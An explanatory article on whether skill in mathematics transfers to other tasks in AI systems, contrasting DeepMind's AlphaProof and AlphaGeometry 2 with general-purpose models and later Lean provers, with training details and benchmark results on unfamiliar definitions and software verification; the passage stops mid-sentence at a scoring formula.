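# Does skill in mathematics transfer? AI systems trained for mathematics compared with general-purpose models

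## What transfer means, and two ways of training for mathematics

Two main kinds of AI system do mathematics. A specialised prover, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, produces formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step, and little else. A general-purpose model is a language model that developers train on many subjects and that people use for many tasks, including mathematics. Both kinds have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils. AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry program, reached silver level in 2024, and an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI reached gold level in 2025. The question of transfer is whether skill in mathematics brings skill in anything else, such as programming, medicine or ordinary conversation. The answer depends on how a system learned its mathematics and on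 what "transfer" means, since people who argue about the subject often use the word in different senses.

### Training a language model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and adjust those parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of mathematics, but it continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions.

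Developers then train the base model further, in two ways that matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate written solutions to problems. People may write those solutions, but often a stronger model does, a practice known as distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and the training program rewards the good ones, which makes similar attempts more likely. To decide which replies are helpful or polite enough to reward, developers usually rely on human preferences. For mathematics and code, they can use a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is right. It may compare a final number with the known answer, run code against a test suite, or check a formal proof.

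*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment comparing SFT and RL. The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems. For the SFT version, a larger model wrote solutions, the researchers discarded any with a wrong final answer, and the base model learned to copy the rest. For the RL version, the base model got only the problems, wrote its own solutions, and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The training method made a large difference to performance outside mathematics.

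### Formal and informal mathematics

Most mathematics is written informally, in prose and symbols, for a reader who can fill small gaps. For example, here is an informal proof that if n is an even whole number, then mn is even for every whole number m. Since n is even, n = k + k for some whole number k, so mn = m(k + k) = mk + mk, which is also a whole number added to itself.

Formal mathematics puts the same content into a language that a computer can check. The usual choice in AI research is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. With Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics, the theorem and its proof look like this:

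```lean
theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states the theorem. Each line after it is a tactic, a small program that changes what remains to prove. The `obtain` line unpacks the assumption into a number k with n = k + k. The `use` line names m × k as the number that, added to itself, should give mn. Then `rw` replaces n with k + k, and `ring` proves the remaining equation by ordinary algebra. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals, so a person or program can see at once whether the step worked.

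Tactics can be elaborate and can contain bugs. According to Lean's reference manual, these bugs do not threaten the correctness of a proof, because every tactic must produce an object that is checked separately by the kernel, a small central program that does nothing else. The kernel cannot check whether the first line means what the mathematician intended, so if someone translates a problem wrongly, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean also has uses outside mathematics. Its own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, makes no sharp distinction between proving a theorem and proving that a program, a chip or a network protocol meets its specification.

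### Specialised provers and general-purpose models

AlphaProof works entirely inside Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system reads the current facts and goals, proposes a tactic, and repeats the process from the resulting state. Its output is Lean code, and it cannot take in or answer a question about the side effects of a drug.

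OpenAI's model for the 2025 IMO wrote its proofs in prose. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), it worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the contestants did, without the internet or mathematical software. Three former IMO medallists gave its proofs 35 out of 42 points. A model of this type can also write an essay or a computer program. Alex Wei, one of the three researchers behind it, told the magazine that the team wanted methods that "don't just work for math".

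In practice the two routes overlap a good deal. Provers usually start out as language models. AlphaProof's network was first pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translated AlphaProof's training problems into Lean. Newer systems combine methods further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes two of them in its survey of the field: Harmonic's Aristotle, which joins a proof-search model to a component that reasons informally, and Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned during training to call outside tools. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which also work in Lean, each solved all 12. General-purpose models are also trained on a great deal of mathematics, in pretraining and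 often again in RL.

Because of this overlap, people disagree over labels. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2025 model, along with Google's Gemini Deep Think, as "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", whereas OpenAI calls its model general-purpose. Both descriptions have some basis, since the OpenAI team did set out to do well at this one competition. The more useful test is the range of tasks a system can take on, whatever share of its training was mathematics. By that test, OpenAI's model is general-purpose and AlphaProof is not.

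### Three meanings of transfer

In the first sense, transfer happens within a model, when training it on mathematics changes how well it does other tasks, for better or worse. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the base model scored 10.0 per cent on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RL version, trained only on mathematics problems, scored 28.2 per cent. The SFT version that trained on the same problems by copying the larger model's long chains of reasoning scored 1.7 per cent. The RL version's gain may come more from answering in the expected form than from better understanding, since a base model that scores 10 per cent may simply be failing to do so.

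People also use "transfer" to mean that a training method that worked in one field works again when researchers use it to train a new system in another. AlphaProof is an example. Its method comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by trial and error, with a neural network to guide its search. Hubert and colleagues kept the trial and error and the guided search, but replaced the rules of the game with Lean. They also had to supply millions of different statements for the prover to start from, whereas a chess game always starts from the same position. The researchers carried over their knowledge of how to train such a system but none of AlphaZero's chess skill, so AlphaProof cannot play chess.

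Models that score higher in mathematics also tend to score higher elsewhere. This correlation across models may come from something that improves many skills at once. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power to write out intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A developer who adopts this technique can see scores rise in all three, even if the improvement in mathematics contributed nothing to the other two.

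Each of these can hold without the others. AlphaZero's recipe carried over to proofs without any transfer within a model, since the researchers trained a new network. Conversely, training a model on mathematics might improve its open-ended conversation, even though the same recipe can't be applied directly to conversation because no verifier exists for it. A common cause can also produce correlation without either kind of transfer.

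Transfer within a model can also occur where there is no correlation across models, as results from Huan and colleagues show. For the base model, two SFT versions and the RL version, in that order, the averages were 27.7, 32.3, 49.8 and 53.8 per cent in mathematics, and 45.7, 29.0, 21.1 and 53.2 per cent on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The correlation between the two sets of averages is only about 0.04, although the RL model improved on the base model in both. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation for models in general, but they do show that a correlation near zero can hide large effects of opposite sign.

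### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as the spread of a skill between closely related domains, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as its spread between loosely related ones, such as from algebra to Chinese. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, with the true area revealed after each guess, and then tested them on other shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, and for all but one person it was smaller on unfamiliar shapes than on familiar ones. Thorndike and Woodworth thought it likely that practice spreads only where two tasks share identical elements. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that the apparent benefits of teaching children chess or music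 shrank as the quality of the experiments rose. Researchers had hoped for more because chess masters and expert musicians appear to be more intelligent than average. The largest synthesis that Gobet and Sala describe draws on 14 meta-analyses and 21,968 participants. It estimates far transfer at 0.12 standard deviations, but this falls to zero once the comparison group also has some activity to do and the analysis allows for unpublished results. Near transfer remains after these corrections. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review of cognitive training for sport, treats the synthesis as the current state of the evidence, though a group of 48 researchers in the field had published a more hopeful view in 2019.

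For a language model trained on algebra problems, near transfer means better results in another branch of mathematics, such as geometry or combinatorics. Far transfer means better results on medical questions or in conversation. Programming and physics are somewhere in between. This ordering is a judgement, and others are reasonable. Huan and colleagues group their tests by how much reasoning each one needs, so they put medical questions with programming and planning, and conversation in a separate group.

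The findings on people supply the terms for discussing transfer, but they should not be used to predict how models will behave. A course of memory exercises adds little to a lifetime of other learning, whereas further training can change every parameter in a network. The drop from 10.0 to 1.7 per cent on CoQA also has no obvious human counterpart, since people do not lose the ability to hold a conversation by taking an algebra course.

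### Why mathematics became the main training ground

RL needs many problems and a verdict on each attempt to solve them, and mathematics supplies both easily. Huan and colleagues point out that mathematical problems are well-posed and their solutions unambiguous. The answer is often a single number or expression. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, so a training program can judge millions of attempts without a person checking them. Wei made the same point to Scientific American, saying that readers disagree far more about poetry than about whether a proof is correct. Medical advice would be slower still to check, since a doctor would have to read each answer or someone would have to wait to see whether a patient recovered.

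Problems are plentiful because schools, universities and competitions have been writing them for generations, and they vary widely in difficulty. Wei described this range by how long a strong human solver needs, from a second or two for primary-school homework to around ten minutes for a problem from a US national contest and ninety minutes for one from the IMO. Developers can therefore keep finding problems a little beyond what a model can do. Problems written in Lean are much scarcer, so DeepMind translated about a million ordinary ones into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to attempt.

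The simplest check, matching a final number, does not test the reasoning, and a model can reach the right number by a bad argument. Hubert and colleagues describe rigorously checking informal reasoning as an open research problem and Lean as a way around it. OpenAI's team wanted proofs in prose, so it had neither an answer key nor a kernel to rely on. Sheryl Hsu, another member of the team, told Scientific American that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. She said OpenAI was already applying parts of the project beyond mathematics, including the ability to grade outputs other than single answers.

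## How AlphaProof was trained and what it could do

Lean's kernel could check every proof AlphaProof produced, an advantage that OpenAI's team lacked. Google DeepMind's researchers could therefore have AlphaProof attempt tens of millions of problems without anyone reading the results. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, more than a year after AlphaProof became well known for its performance at the 2024 IMO.

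### The proof network

AlphaProof's learned component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of general-purpose models. The network takes the facts and goals that Lean displays partway through a proof and outputs a set of suggested tactics. It also outputs a number called the value, which estimates how much of the proof remains.

The network went through two stages of training before any RL. Pretraining used 300 billion tokens, and the batch sizes and step counts that Hubert and colleagues list imply about fifty passes through them, far more than is usual for a general-purpose model. After pretraining, the network could continue a piece of code or mathematics, but it had little practice in choosing tactics.

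SFT supplied that practice with 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a human author had used there. This stage lasted 500 steps, compared with 3 million for pretraining. Afterwards the network could suggest a plausible next tactic for most ordinary states, but there was little more human work to imitate. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) attributes the limited progress of earlier machine-learning work in formal languages to the shortage of human-written formal mathematics.

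### A million problems and eighty million statements

DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to translate its million prose problems into Lean, which produced 80 million statements, about eighty for each problem. The statements came without proofs, but RL needs only problems, not solutions. The team measured translation quality on fifty past IMO problems and fifty from the Putnam competition.

Many of the translations were bound to be wrong, but this matters less in training than in a competition. A mistranslated statement is still precise, so Lean can check a proof of it. For example, if "every whole number greater than 2 is different from 2" is mistranslated as "every whole number greater than 2 is different from 3", the new statement is false, since 3 is a counterexample, but the prover can still learn by disproving it. AlphaProof therefore spent half of its attempts in the main training run trying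 to disprove statements.

### One small goal in Lean

Suppose that AlphaProof receives this statement to prove:

```lean
theorem small (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) : 0 < n ∧ n ≠ 2 := by
```

The network's input is the state that Lean displays:

```
n : ℕ
h : 2 < n
⊢ 0 < n ∧ n ≠ 2
```

The first two lines give the available facts: n is a natural number, and h is the name of the assumption that n is greater than 2. The symbol ⊢ marks what remains to prove, and ∧ means "and".

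Suppose the network suggests `constructor`, a tactic that splits an "and" into its two halves. Lean runs it and returns two goals, `0 < n` and `n ≠ 2`, each with the same facts above it. For `0 < n`, the network might suggest `exact h`, which uses the assumption h as the proof. Lean returns an error because "2 is less than n" and "0 is less than n" are different statements, even though the first implies the second. If the network instead suggests `omega`, a tactic that does arithmetic with whole numbers, it closes this goal, and a second `omega` closes the other.

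AlphaProof gets no credit for an unfinished proof. A finished proof loses one point for each tactic, and where the proof splits, only the longest branch counts. The proof above therefore scores −2, for `constructor` and one `omega`. Using `omega` alone could have closed the original goal and scored −1, so the scoring favours shorter proofs. Successful proofs become training data. From them, the network learns which tactics worked in each state, and it adjusts its value for that state towards the score that the rest of the proof earned.

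The search needs the value because Lean accepts many steps that don't help prove the goal. For instance, the tactic `clear h` deletes the assumption `h`. Lean reports no error, but the goal can no longer be proved, since n might be 0. Only the value can steer the search away from such a state.

### Searching for longer proofs

A competition problem can require dozens of such choices, and the network's first suggestion is often wrong. AlphaProof therefore builds a tree of possible proofs, using a modified form of AlphaZero's search. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* describes the original idea: a network judges single moves, and its judgements guide a search that looks further ahead. At a state s, AlphaZero's rule picks the move a with the highest value of

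Q(s, a) + c(s) × P(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after making that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c(s) is a factor that grows slowly with N(s). Moves that have gone well score highly through Q, while the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves the search has hardly tried. This bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

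Two changes adapt this to proofs. First, chess has a short list of legal moves, but the number of possible tactics is practically unlimited, so AlphaProof's network samples six at a time, and the search samples more at states it visits often. Second, a chess move leads to a single position, but a tactic like `constructor` can leave several goals, all of which must be proved. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, the search passes back the result for the hardest of these goals. An average would be misleading because the proof fails if one goal is impossible, even if the other nine are easy.

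### The main training run

The main RL run started with the fine-tuned network and the 80 million statements, and it produced a stronger network and a growing stock of proofs. A program that the team called the matchmaker chose which statement to attempt and how long to search. According to Hubert and colleagues, it gave a weight of 1 to "interesting" statements, roughly those that the network could prove on some attempts but not reliably. Undecided statements had a weight of 0.1, thoroughly mastered statements 0.001, and disproved statements zero. Most of the effort therefore went to problems at the edge of what the network could do.

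The search for a proof of a statement began with 250 simulations, each a single pass down the search tree. The number of simulations allowed rose by 17 per cent after every failure, reaching its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. Training drew on a store of 60 million state–tactic pairs. A tenth of the training data still came from the human proofs in Mathlib, presumably to stop the network from drifting too far from ordinary Lean. As the network improved, it proved harder statements, and those proofs gave it harder examples to learn from. The run took a million training steps, and Google DeepMind dates it to the weeks before the 2024 competition.

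### Training on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to learn during the attempt. This method, test-time RL, starts with one Lean statement that an ordinary search has failed to prove. The system generates related statements, up to millions of them according to Hubert and colleagues, and runs the training loop on those and the original. This produces a version of the network adapted to that one problem and, if the method succeeds, a proof.

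Jason Rute (2024), a researcher on machine learning for theorem proving, recalled in a forum discussion that Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had given examples of such variants in an interview. Kohli said the system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. Mathematicians who are stuck often do the same, but AlphaProof changes its parameters in response, so it can use what it learns from the easier cases when it returns to the original.

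This is a very narrow form of transfer within a model. Practicing on variants of a problem about functions helps the model solve that problem, and the procedure isn't meant to help with anything else.

### AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind used a separate program, AlphaGeometry2, for geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of deduction. It takes problems written in its own small language. For example, the goal of showing that a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the lines BA and BC form the same angle as the lines CB and CA.

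The engine derives every fact it can from the given ones. If the desired conclusion is not among them, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point where a line meets a circle, and the engine runs again. Many olympiad proofs depend on finding the right addition. The language model uses the Gemini architecture, but DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems, so it did not have Gemini's general knowledge. A faster engine can test more suggestions, and on 25 IMO problems the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds with the old engine to 3.4 seconds with the new one.

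AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, or 84 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor. Its language can express only 44 of the 50. The other six involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. The program is therefore limited mainly by what its language can express. Translating problems into that language required a different kind of system. Chervonyi and colleagues found that Gemini, given several dozen examples, could correctly translate 33 of the 44.

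### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, of which two were in algebra and one in number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest of the competition, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, by adding a point E to the diagram, which created several pairs of similar triangles. Neither system solved Problems 3 or 5, both in combinatorics. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 points out of 42. This was the top of the silver range, as gold required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

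The contestants had nine hours in all, while AlphaProof took up to three days to solve a problem. AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds once it had the formal statement. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the result is not evidence that the system could understand a competition paper.

AlphaProof also had help with the answers. Four of the problems required finding an answer as well as proving it. Problem 2, for instance, asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and someone has to find the answer, the single pair (1, 1), before Lean can check a proof of it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind credited AlphaProof with determining the answers. A reader quotes a more specific passage from the *Nature* paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread opened by co-author Eric Wieser. According to that passage, Gemini 1.5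 Pro, a general-purpose model, used Python to generate hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them for all four problems. One of the four was Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, so AlphaProof had the right answer available but still could not prove it.

The IMO result was the combined work of AI systems and people. Gemini supplied AlphaProof's training problems and the candidate answers, and people supplied the formal statements. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 produced the proofs, which had been the hardest part for earlier systems.

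### Results by branch of mathematics

A single competition has too few problems to show much about strengths and weaknesses. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on two larger sets of past problems in Lean, one from the IMO and one from the Putnam. They measured computing power by the time used on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Two TPU-minutes could mean one chip running for two minutes or two chips running for one minute. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved, with test-time RL used for those in the two right-hand columns.

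| Problems | 2 TPU-minutes each | 12 TPU-hours each | 50 TPU-days each | 500 TPU-days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| IMO, number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IMO, combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Putnam, algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam, analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam, number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
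| Putnam, linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Putnam, geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics than in algebra. With 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved a smaller share of the IMO's combinatorics problems than it solved in algebra with two TPU-minutes, despite using 360,000 times as much compute. Its two failures in 2024 were therefore typical. One likely reason is that combinatorics problems often describe an unusual situation, such as a snail crossing a board full of hidden monsters in Problem 5. A person can reason about such a situation in a few sentences, but a Lean proof must build each step from definitions, and Mathlib has fewer ready-made results to help. Algebra problems are already much closer to formal language.

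AlphaProof was weaker in combinatorics than in algebra and number theory, even though all these problems came from similar competitions, the same network attempted them, and the same kernel checked its work. If skill can be so uneven within competition mathematics, a high overall score is weak evidence about skill in tasks less like it.

The contribution of test-time RL is harder to judge. Rute suspected in August 2024, when DeepMind had published only an outline of the method, that test-time RL was the main advance over earlier systems. Scores rise in nearly every row when it is used, but the computing budget also rises a hundredfold between the second and third columns, so some of the gain might have come from a longer ordinary search. AlphaProof solved more than half of its eventual total of IMO algebra problems in two TPU-minutes, so the main training run clearly accounts for a good deal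 of its performance. The drop in Putnam geometry is probably noise, as scores of 30 and 35 per cent would fit a group of only twenty problems, where they would differ by one problem.

### What the design rules out

AlphaProof takes a precise statement in Lean and searches for a proof or a disproof. Its inputs and outputs give it no way to ask what a vague question means, explain its proof to a student, look something up on the internet or judge whether a problem is worth solving. These limits differ from its weakness in combinatorics, which a test can reveal because the system can at least attempt the problems.

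AlphaProof's proofs also show how specific its skill is. For an inequality from the 2020 IMO, it found a proof of just two tactics. The first uses Mathlib's version of a standard inequality between two kinds of average, and the second passes the result to an automatic routine for non-linear arithmetic, along with some well-chosen hints. Choosing hints that make the routine succeed takes expertise, but much of that expertise is in Lean. When the mathematician Timothy Chow tried to run another of the published proofs in November 2025, he got an error. Another participant in a forum thread explained that one of the tactics had changed substantially, so the proof depended on an older version of the software.

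Whether AlphaProof's skill transfers depends on which part of the system is meant. The trained network, which has 3 billion parameters, might be a useful starting point for another task, such as writing code, but Hubert and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. The method should work wherever a program can display the current state, check a result reliably and supply a great many problems. Proving that software meets its specification fits that description well, but nursing does not. A general-purpose model could also use AlphaProof as a tool, by translating part of a problem into Lean and using the proof that came back. The combined system would then be more capable outside pure mathematics, even though AlphaProof itself had learned nothing new.

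Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the paper, reports that AlphaProof's developers note its limitations on other kinds of difficult mathematical problems and leave these for future research.

### The provers that followed

Most later provers keep more of a general-purpose language model than AlphaProof did. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 all appeared in 2025, and anyone can download their parameters. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also helped prepare the training data by breaking hard theorems into smaller steps, which a smaller prover then proved. Kimina-Prover, from the Numina project and the company Moonshot AI, started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It reasons at length in prose mixed with fragments of Lean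 and then writes a whole proof, without AlphaProof's tree search. Goedel-Prover-V2, from a team led by Princeton University, also started from Qwen models and writes whole proofs, but it can use Lean's error messages to correct them.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 goes further in this direction. It is an agent, a language model that takes actions and responds to their results, and it can test a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib or run a calculation before it continues. Harmonic's Aristotle is closer to AlphaProof because a trained network guides its search over steps in Lean. It adds a language model that plans the proof in prose and proposes lemmas, and, like DeepMind's 2024 system, it has a separate solver for geometry.

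Researchers can test directly for transfer within provers built on general-purpose models. Kimina-Prover, for example, can accept a question about medicine or a request for a poem, whatever the quality of its reply, so a researcher could compare its answers with those of the Qwen model it started from. This comparison isn't possible with AlphaProof.

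## What training on formal proofs carries over to

Researchers have tested Kimina-Prover and similar systems on mathematics with unfamiliar definitions and on proofs that programs are correct. It is harder to tell whether training on formal proofs also improves informal reasoning.

### Unfamiliar definitions

Most provers learn from Lean code that uses Mathlib's definitions, and the standard competition benchmarks use them too. Research often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well provers handle such definitions, using 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's undergraduate textbook *Analysis I*. Tao builds much of the subject from scratch, including the natural numbers, so Mathlib's theorems about natural numbers do not apply directly to his.

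Taylor and colleagues prepared two versions of every exercise. One kept Tao's definitions, and the prompt included every definition needed to state the problem. The other restated the exercise with Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote the restatements, and people with experience of both Lean and the course material corrected 33 of them. The provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general-purpose models had 8. The table gives the percentage of exercises that each model solved at least once.

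| Model | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 72.7 | 49.3 | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 70.7 | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.3 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 54.7 | 38.0 | 16.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 50.0 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7 | 46.0 | 14.7 |
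| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 22.7 |

The provers scored 26 percentage points lower on average in Tao's version than in Mathlib's, and the gap was much larger on exercises that needed many new definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none, they averaged 67 per cent in Tao's version and 68 per cent in Mathlib's. On the 34 that needed ten or more, they averaged 6 per cent in Tao's version and 53 per cent in Mathlib's.

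Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalise poorly to new definitions. That is probably part of the explanation, but equivalent statements can also need proofs of very different lengths. For example, one exercise asks for a proof that P(m) is true for every m ≤ n, given that P(n) is true and that P(m + 1) always implies P(m). Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of its 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Mathlib has the basic facts about ≤ ready to use. In Tao's version, m ≤ n means only that n = m + a for some a, so the model has to prove those facts first.

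The general-purpose models faced the same extra work and mostly lost less. This suggests that the provers' training accounts for some of their larger drop, although the comparison is rough because the numbers of attempts differed. Without Tao's definitions in the prompt, Kimina-Prover solved 30 exercises instead of 33, so it can't have made much use of them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B clearly did use them, since it fell from 74 to 46.

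A prover also needs access to new definitions before it can use them. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) collected 762 theorems whose proofs depend on material written earlier in the same project. The theorems come from six Lean sources, including a physics library and a project on the prime number theorem. Many provers at the time received only the current facts and goals, as AlphaProof does, so they had no access to lemmas recently added to a project. Models that Hu and colleagues trained to read the preceding file did substantially better. The advantage was not clear on miniF2F, a popular set of formal competition problems, so a prover's score on miniF2F is a poor guide to how it will perform in a real project.

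*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from work that Lean users had left unfinished. Users type `sorry` to postpone part of a proof, and Lean accepts the gap with a warning. The researchers selected 1,000 recent gaps from active projects and gave each model 32 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B filled 11.3 per cent and Kimina-Prover-8B filled 7.7 per cent. A fixed list of Lean's own tactics, with no language model, filled 8.4 per cent.

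These scores are very low for models that do well on competition problems, but they have several possible causes. Letson and colleagues point out that both provers trained on older versions of Lean and learned to prove whole theorems rather than fill gaps. Some gaps may also be impossible to fill because the statement is false. Still, the general-purpose models were tested on the same gaps, and those that could retry using Lean's error messages filled 27 to 30 per cent. One gap came from a project on Brownian motion, which uses its own definition of a certain kind of continuity. Goedel-Prover-V2 outlined a proof but put another `sorry` at each step. Google's Gemini Flash 3, with the help of error messages, filled the gap by supplying the two properties that the project's definition requires.

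The largest gap is in a field that Mathlib does not cover. *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) concerns combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in strings of letters. A typical definition is a border, a shorter string that both starts and ends a word, as "ab" does in "abcab". Srinivasan and Patawar wrote a Lean library for the field and tested systems on 90 theorems. The specialised provers proved between one and eight of them, and a general-purpose model on its own proved 53. The total rose to 87 with a structured guide to the library and an agent loop, which lets a model try a proof, read Lean's response and try again. Srinivasan and Patawar designed the library, the theorems and the winning system, so I would trust the ordering more than the exact figures.

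### Proving that software is correct

In Lean, a program is a definition, and its specification can be a theorem about that definition. This program returns the larger of two numbers:

```lean
def larger (a b : ℕ) : ℕ := if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_spec (a b : ℕ) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧
    b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
```

According to the theorem, the result is at least as large as each input and is equal to one of them (∨ means "or"). Testing the program covers only the pairs of numbers that someone tries, whereas a proof covers every pair. Many specifications also include a precondition, for instance that a list is not empty. If P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the required relation between input and output, the theorem has the form

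∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)).

In words, the program's output is correct for every input x that meets the precondition. A prover can take a theorem like this as input, just as it can an olympiad problem, so researchers can measure whether skill in one kind of problem extends to the other.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports such a comparison on two benchmarks of small programs, CLEVER and VERINA. Each system received a program and its specification and had to write the proof. The researchers found errors in 23 entries, leaving 32 correct ones from CLEVER and 183 from VERINA.

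| System | CLEVER, of 32 | VERINA, of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 | 159 |
| Claude Code | 31 | 136 |
| Aristotle | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 7 | 34 |
| `grind` | 5 | 33 |

The two best systems, Claude Code and Numina-Lean-Agent, both relied on Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent program, which lets Claude edit files and run commands. Numina-Lean-Agent adds tools to Claude Code for finding theorems and discussing a proof. Kimina-Prover, the only specialised whole-proof model that Sosso and colleagues tested, barely beat `grind`, an automatic tactic that comes with Lean and does not learn.

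Kimina-Prover had one attempt at each proof and received no error messages from Lean, while Claude Code had three attempts and could test its work as it went. Sosso and colleagues think that models like Kimina-Prover might do substantially better with feedback. Aristotle's result suggests they may be right. Harmonic developed Aristotle for mathematics, but with feedback from Lean throughout its search, it came within four proofs of Claude Code on VERINA. Its planning in prose may also have helped, so the comparison can't show how much of its success came from training on formal mathematics.

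In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four provers trained on mathematics, including Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on 427 tasks from CLEVER, VERINA and a benchmark of classical algorithms. With 128 attempts at each task, the best of the four solved about 24 per cent. The team's own model, Goedel-Code-Prover, solved 62 per cent with 8 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 671 billion. It also used a longer, step-by-step search, and the researchers did not equalise computing power, so the gap does not come from training alone.

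Li and colleagues give several reasons why mathematical provers struggle with programs. Textbooks and websites contain plenty of prose about how to prove theorems, but almost none about how to prove that a program meets its specification. Each program also introduces its own functions, which no library of known facts covers, much like the difficulty with Tao's definitions. The tactics that are useful for programs also differ from those used in mathematics.

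Their solution was to train a model specifically to break a goal into smaller lemmas. They started from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on about 430,000 examples produced with the help of larger models. In the RL stage, the model proposed lemmas for a goal G and received the score

max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0).

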